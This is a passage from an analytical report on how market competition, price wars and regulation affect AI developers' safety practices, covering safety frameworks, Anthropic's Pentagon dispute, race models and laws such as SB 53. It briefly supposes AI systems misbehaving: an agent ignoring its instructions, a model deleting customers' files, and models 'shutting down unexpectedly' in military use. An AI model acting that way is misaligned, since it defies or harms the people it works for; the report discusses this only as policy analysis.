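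Together, the studies suggest that competition should improve the parts of AI safety that customers can see and want. Customers notice when a model deletes their files, just as they notice when a supermarket runs out of milk. Safeguards against bioweapons are more like an emissions test, because most of the people they protect aren't customers, and customers mainly notice them when a model occasionally refuses a request. Developers also run many of their own safety tests, so they face a more direct conflict of interest than the garages did.

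The studies are less useful for estimating the size of the effect in AI. Rose could count accidents over 30 years, but AI developers have had few serious accidents so far, and the worst ones people fear have never happened. A developer could reduce its testing for several years without any visible result, which makes cuts easier to justify and harder for researchers to detect.

### Will customers pay for safety?

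Some safety work pays for itself, because businesses have good reason to want a model that follows instructions, protects their data and doesn't invent facts. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly a third of respondents said their organisations had suffered consequences from inaccurate AI. Menlo Ventures found in the same year that businesses chose models mainly for performance and tended not to move to cheaper ones when prices fell. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but Anthropic does sell its models at much higher prices than Meta charges, which supports the finding.

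This is evidence that customers will pay for reliability, but it is weaker evidence about whether they will pay to prevent disasters. Reliability and disaster prevention overlap most in alignment. An AI agent that ignores its instructions is a nuisance to a bank today, but a much more powerful agent that did so could endanger everyone. A developer that gets its agents to follow instructions in order to win the bank's business may also make some progress on preventing the more dangerous failure.

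Customers mainly reward developers for fixing failures that happen often enough to notice. If a model damages a file once in every 100 tasks, a company that runs 10,000 tasks a month will see about 100 failures a month and complain. If the model does something catastrophic once in every billion tasks, the same company would expect to wait more than 8,000 years to see it. The developer, serving many thousands of such companies, might see it within months. A developer that cut back its search for such rare failures would save money immediately and lose few sales until something went wrong.

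Budgets also limit what customers will pay for. Forrester reported that some organisations had already reduced their use of Anthropic's coding tool because of the cost. Customers might agree that careful testing is valuable and still choose a cheaper supplier, especially if they expect others to pay for the testing.

Employees may be a more dependable source of demand. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down. He claims that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He is not a neutral witness, but the mechanism is plausible, because a few hundred researchers can matter more to a developer than thousands of small customers. A struggling developer also has a reason to protect its safety work,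 since the researchers who care most about it could leave for a competitor when losing them would do the most damage.

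## What happens to safety norms when a safety-focused firm leaves?

No price war has yet driven out a leading developer with strong safety commitments, so the evidence about what would happen to other companies' practices is indirect. It suggests that those companies would keep their written safety rules, partly because some laws now require such rules, but would find it easier to relax them. An exit might also reduce danger, as having fewer competitors does in most models of AI races, though these models usually assume that all competitors are equally careful.

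### How one company influences the rest

A safety-focused developer can set an example that governments may then ask its rivals to follow. It can also publish methods that anyone can use and lobby for laws that bind its rivals. Staff who leave take what they know to their next employer, and customers who get used to the developer's safeguards may ask other suppliers for the same.

If Anthropic disappeared, other developers could still use its published methods. Google, for example, could build the cheap classifiers that Anthropic has described, though somebody else would have to pay for the next version. Most of Anthropic's researchers would probably find jobs at other leading developers and might improve practices there.

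Anthropic's lobbying would stop. It endorsed California's AI safety law, SB 53, before the governor signed it in September 2025, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation. Its founders are rich enough to keep donating, but lawmakers may listen more to a company that would have to obey the law it supports.

An exit can also weaken safety norms elsewhere in the industry. If Anthropic failed after a price war, investors might conclude that caution had ruined it, even if the real cause was a rival's subsidy. Managers at other firms would then find it harder to defend spending on safety.

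### How safety frameworks spread

According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, after developing it with METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. METR published a more general proposal later that month. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Four companies had frameworks when *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* came out in September 2024, and twelve had them by December 2025.

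The frameworks have much the same structure, which suggests copying. Most contain what Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, called if-then commitments: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place.

The timing of these safety frameworks has more to do with governments. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before an AI summit opened in Seoul. At that summit 16 companies, including the three that already had one, promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI released frameworks or drafts in the first ten days of that month. More than half of the frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

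Developers might also have been reacting independently to the same dangers. In that case, companies with similar models should have adopted frameworks at similar times. DeepSeek and Alibaba had models nearly as good as the best by early 2025, but neither had published a framework by the summer of 2026. Promises to governments didn't always lead to a framework either. Zhipu and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments, but neither had published a framework by then.

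Imitation and government pressure are hard to separate because officials may have been imitating Anthropic too. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recounts that the British government asked developers to describe their policies on "responsible capability scaling" before its November 2023 summit. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy weeks earlier. The government probably took the idea from Anthropic or METR and passed it to companies that might have ignored it if it had come from a competitor.

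Anthropic's example therefore probably mattered most in 2023, when governments were looking for something specific to ask for. METR could have proposed the same idea alone, but rivals would have found it easier to dismiss as impractical if no developer had adopted it. The other eleven companies could keep their frameworks without Anthropic, but they might feel less pressure to keep them strict. They can rewrite most of the contents at any time, and several already have. Companies have also kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing their models' weights, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

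### Shut out of the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department gives some idea of what rivals do when a company with stricter rules is excluded. However, Anthropic lost only one group of customers, for political reasons rather than because of price, and it stayed in the AI market.

In early 2026 Claude was the only leading model in the military's classified systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed in January that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to a chronology in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which is based on a court opinion. On 26 February Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the next day.

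| Developer | Outcome | Permitted uses | Control of safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Refused new terms, 26 February | National security work, except lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | No new agreement |
| OpenAI | Agreed, 27 February | All lawful purposes, with stated limits on surveillance and weapons | OpenAI keeps full discretion |
| xAI | Agreed by early March | No apparent restrictions | Not reported |
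| Google | Agreed in late April | Reportedly any lawful government purpose | Google reportedly adjusts them at the government's request |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists Anthropic's two red lines, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract stops the model from directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy already requires human control. Its main addition is to hold the Pentagon to those rules as they stood when the contract was signed, so that, according to OpenAI, the government couldn't use the model under looser rules adopted later. On 2 March, after a weekend of public criticism, OpenAI added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies.

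Google's terms appear looser. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports them from a single anonymous source and notes that, the day before, more than 560 Google employees had signed a letter against such a deal. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained that the company "can't veto usage", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). By 1 May, eight companies had agreed to supply AI to classified networks for "lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026)).

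Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems before Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, so Anthropic's departure can't have caused that change. One of the article's sources said the dispute had helped to "set the tone" for the Pentagon's talks with those three companies. The Pentagon's bargaining position probably mattered more than Anthropic's absence. Each company that signed made the next refusal less effective, and the others could see what had happened to Anthropic when it refused.

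Some consumers rewarded Anthropic. Daily US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% after OpenAI announced its deal, and downloads fell by 13%, according to Sensor Tower figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires*. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes the app on a given day, about four in 1,000 did after the announcement.

Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store that weekend. Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026) indicates that it had ranked 124th a month earlier and had already climbed about 100 places by 22 February. The dispute can therefore explain only the last part of the rise, although that part takes the most downloads. The backlash may have persuaded OpenAI to tighten its wording, but it didn't stop Google from signing two months later.

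The courts have disagreed about the government's response. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety and blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

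On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

If the ruling stands, the government can treat a supplier's limits on military use as a security risk, which makes such limits more expensive for every developer. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Nolan reports that Anthropic has also warned that other customers may delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. A developer with less money than Anthropic would find it harder to refuse the government, so a price war could weaken these limits even if no developer left the market.

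### Start-ups that lost their teams

Three American start-ups gave up most of their work on leading models in 2024 after larger companies hired their founders and licensed their technology. These deals show what can happen to a company's promises when its researchers leave.

Inflection is the most relevant of the three. It was a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, and in 2023 it joined Google, OpenAI and others in making voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In March 2024 it lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft. The remaining company signed the Seoul commitments two months later, but it was not among the twelve companies with published frameworks at the end of 2025. Microsoft had published one, so the researchers moved to a company whose rules were, on paper, at least comparable to Inflection's.

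In June 2024, Amazon hired the chief executive and much of the team of Adept, a developer of AI agents. Adept said that continuing to build its own general models would have required devoting much of its attention to raising money. Amazon published a safety framework the following February.

In August 2024 Google hired the founders of Character.AI, a chatbot company popular with teenagers, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Character.AI stayed in business and relied more on other companies' models. In November 2025 it made its largest safety change, barring under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. By then several families had sued, including one whose 14-year-old son had killed himself. Lawsuits and public pressure are more likely to have caused the change than the Google deal.

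None of these start-ups had safety rules as detailed as Anthropic's, so their deals don't show how rivals behave after a safety leader leaves the market. They do show a weakness in voluntary commitments, which bind only the company that made them. Once its researchers leave and it stops training leading models, that company can keep its commitments without making anything safer. A buyer that wanted Anthropic's researchers but not its safety framework could hire them in the same way, if they were willing to go.

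### The bankers' climate alliance

One voluntary norm in banking collapsed quickly. In April 2021, 43 banks founded the UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance and promised to bring the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050. More than 100 other banks joined over the next few years.

Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. By 7 January the other five of the six largest American banks had left too. Large Canadian and Japanese banks followed. In April 2025 the remaining members loosened their rules, which had required them to aim for no more than 1.5°C of warming. HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer, and in October the members voted to close the alliance.

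Each departure made it easier for the next bank to go, but the banks also shared a reason to leave. Republican officials had accused them of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to restrict lending to oil companies, and the election made that accusation more threatening. We therefore can't tell how many would have left if Goldman had stayed. Loosening the rules didn't stop the others from leaving, which is a bad sign for safety frameworks that let developers relax their safeguards to match a rival's.

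The comparison has limits. The banks left an agreement but stayed in business, whereas an AI developer's exit would also remove a competitor. Safety frameworks belong to individual companies, so they don't need a minimum number of members. Most banks also kept their own climate targets at first, although Wells Fargo, within three months of leaving, dropped its 2050 goal for the emissions it finances.

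The norm may not have changed banks' behaviour much before it collapsed. Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found in 2024 that banks with net-zero commitments had not reduced lending to the sectors they targeted any more than other banks had. If safety frameworks similarly record what developers would have done anyway, losing them would matter less.

### Could one fewer competitor make AI safer?

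There is a serious argument that the world would be safer without Anthropic. Its models are among the most capable, so each release pushes OpenAI and Google to respond sooner. Its reputation for safety may attract researchers who would otherwise refuse to help build such systems. It has also said that it wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. If it left, the remaining companies would have one fewer rival and could spend longer on testing.

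*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model behind this argument. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

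Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e on average. But it also takes an extra risk in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in n if there are n teams. Balancing the two gives:

s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives a number above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams reduces safety, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking a risk. The table applies the model's formulas to some examples.

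| What each team knows | e | μ | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Everybody's capability | 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Only its own capability | 0.5 | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Only its own capability | 0.5 | 6 | 2.1% | 0.5% |

In the last row, extra teams make the race safer. When capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners on safety does, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others.

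The model treats all teams as equally careful by nature, so it can't show what happens when an unusually careful one leaves. Suppose three developers are equally likely to win, and their AI systems would cause a disaster with probabilities of 5%, 15% and 15%. The average risk is about 12%, and it rises to 15% if the careful developer leaves and the others don't change. Its exit reduces the risk only if the other two respond by making their own systems more than a fifth less likely to cause a disaster.

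Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, comes closer to testing this. Each lab chooses how much of its computing to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard (the monthly risks added up) by at least:

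N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly loss from waiting, 0.25%. The first term multiplies r by N because each lab bears only one Nth of the hazard it adds. The second term is the advantage a lab gains over its rivals by being early, which depends on how much being early helps (κ) and the prize's share of the industry's value (π). With Gan's numbers, the total is 8.3% for three labs and 5% for two. With two labs instead of three, developing AI that surpasses human experts therefore takes about 28 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53%.

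Losing one competitor helps this much because all three labs were racing. Gan also considers a lab that stays in the market but cuts its capability research to almost nothing. Its two rivals then slow down somewhat, and the chance of catastrophe is 57%. If that lab left, the chance would fall only to 53%, the figure for a two-lab race. In this model, losing a lab that was already holding back therefore reduces the risk by four percentage points, compared with 22 for a lab that races. Anthropic, which delayed one model by six weeks, is much closer to a lab that races than to one that has almost stopped capability research.

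Gan describes the sizes of these effects as illustrative and took the 75% from another group's scenario. The model assumes that all labs spend the same share of their computing on safety, so it leaves out any advantage a departing lab has in making its AI systems safe. It also leaves out the money labs earn from customers during the race, so it can't be used to predict how a price war would affect the race.

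Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that dividing the same resources among more companies increases the danger. But in their model, a company that can convincingly commit to caution makes its rivals slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Losing that company could therefore speed up the rest. Gan, however, finds that near a symmetric race, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is large enough, and otherwise speed up.

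The two models also differ on what happens to a departing company's resources. Gan gives each lab its own computing, which leaves the race when the lab does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool among the companies in the race. The second assumption fits Anthropic better, because Amazon and Google would still own the data centres it rents and could use them for their own models. In the second model, extra resources can make companies safer when there are few companies, so a price war that used up the survivors' resources could cancel some of the benefit of having fewer companies.

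Other research suggests that companies' incentives and positions in the race matter as well as the number of competitors. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a first-mover advantage can make companies release AI too early, but that companies may also wait too long to learn from a rival's experience. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were losing a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. If Anthropic's exit left one company far behind another, the trailing company might take more risks despite having fewer rivals.

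### What the law requires without Anthropic

Laws can preserve a norm after the company that started it has gone. The table compares the main rules on leading models.

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves to developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | Which risks are acceptable and which safeguards to use |
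| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | Much the same |
| EU AI Act, in force for these models since August 2025 | Assess and reduce large-scale risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | How to comply, and much of the judgement about acceptable risk |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Nothing binding; companies promise internal controls and outside audits | Whether to keep the promise, and how fast to develop |

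California's SB 53 would stop a large developer from quietly dropping its safety framework after Anthropic left. But the developer could still weaken the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days, and the state would then enforce the weaker version. The law's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

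New York's legislature originally wanted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version it agreed on with the governor dropped that ban and follows California's law more closely.

The EU goes further by asking developers to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and not to proceed if a model exceeds it. These terms are in a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused, though the Act still applies to Meta. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion for Alphabet based on its 2025 revenue.

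Even the European rules depend partly on the most careful companies. The EU's code of practice often calls for "state-of-the-art" tests and safeguards, and regulators judge what is possible partly by what leading developers already do. If Anthropic stopped improving its safeguards, the standard for everyone else might rise more slowly.

The White House Accord has the widest support among American developers. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all signed it, as did the chipmaker Nvidia. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. The companies plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may raise antitrust concerns like those the banks faced.

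Bills before Congress would replace more of what developers now do voluntarily. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three, none of which had become law by 4 December. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Either of these two could partly replace the promises to pause that developers have abandoned, whether or not Anthropic survived. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.
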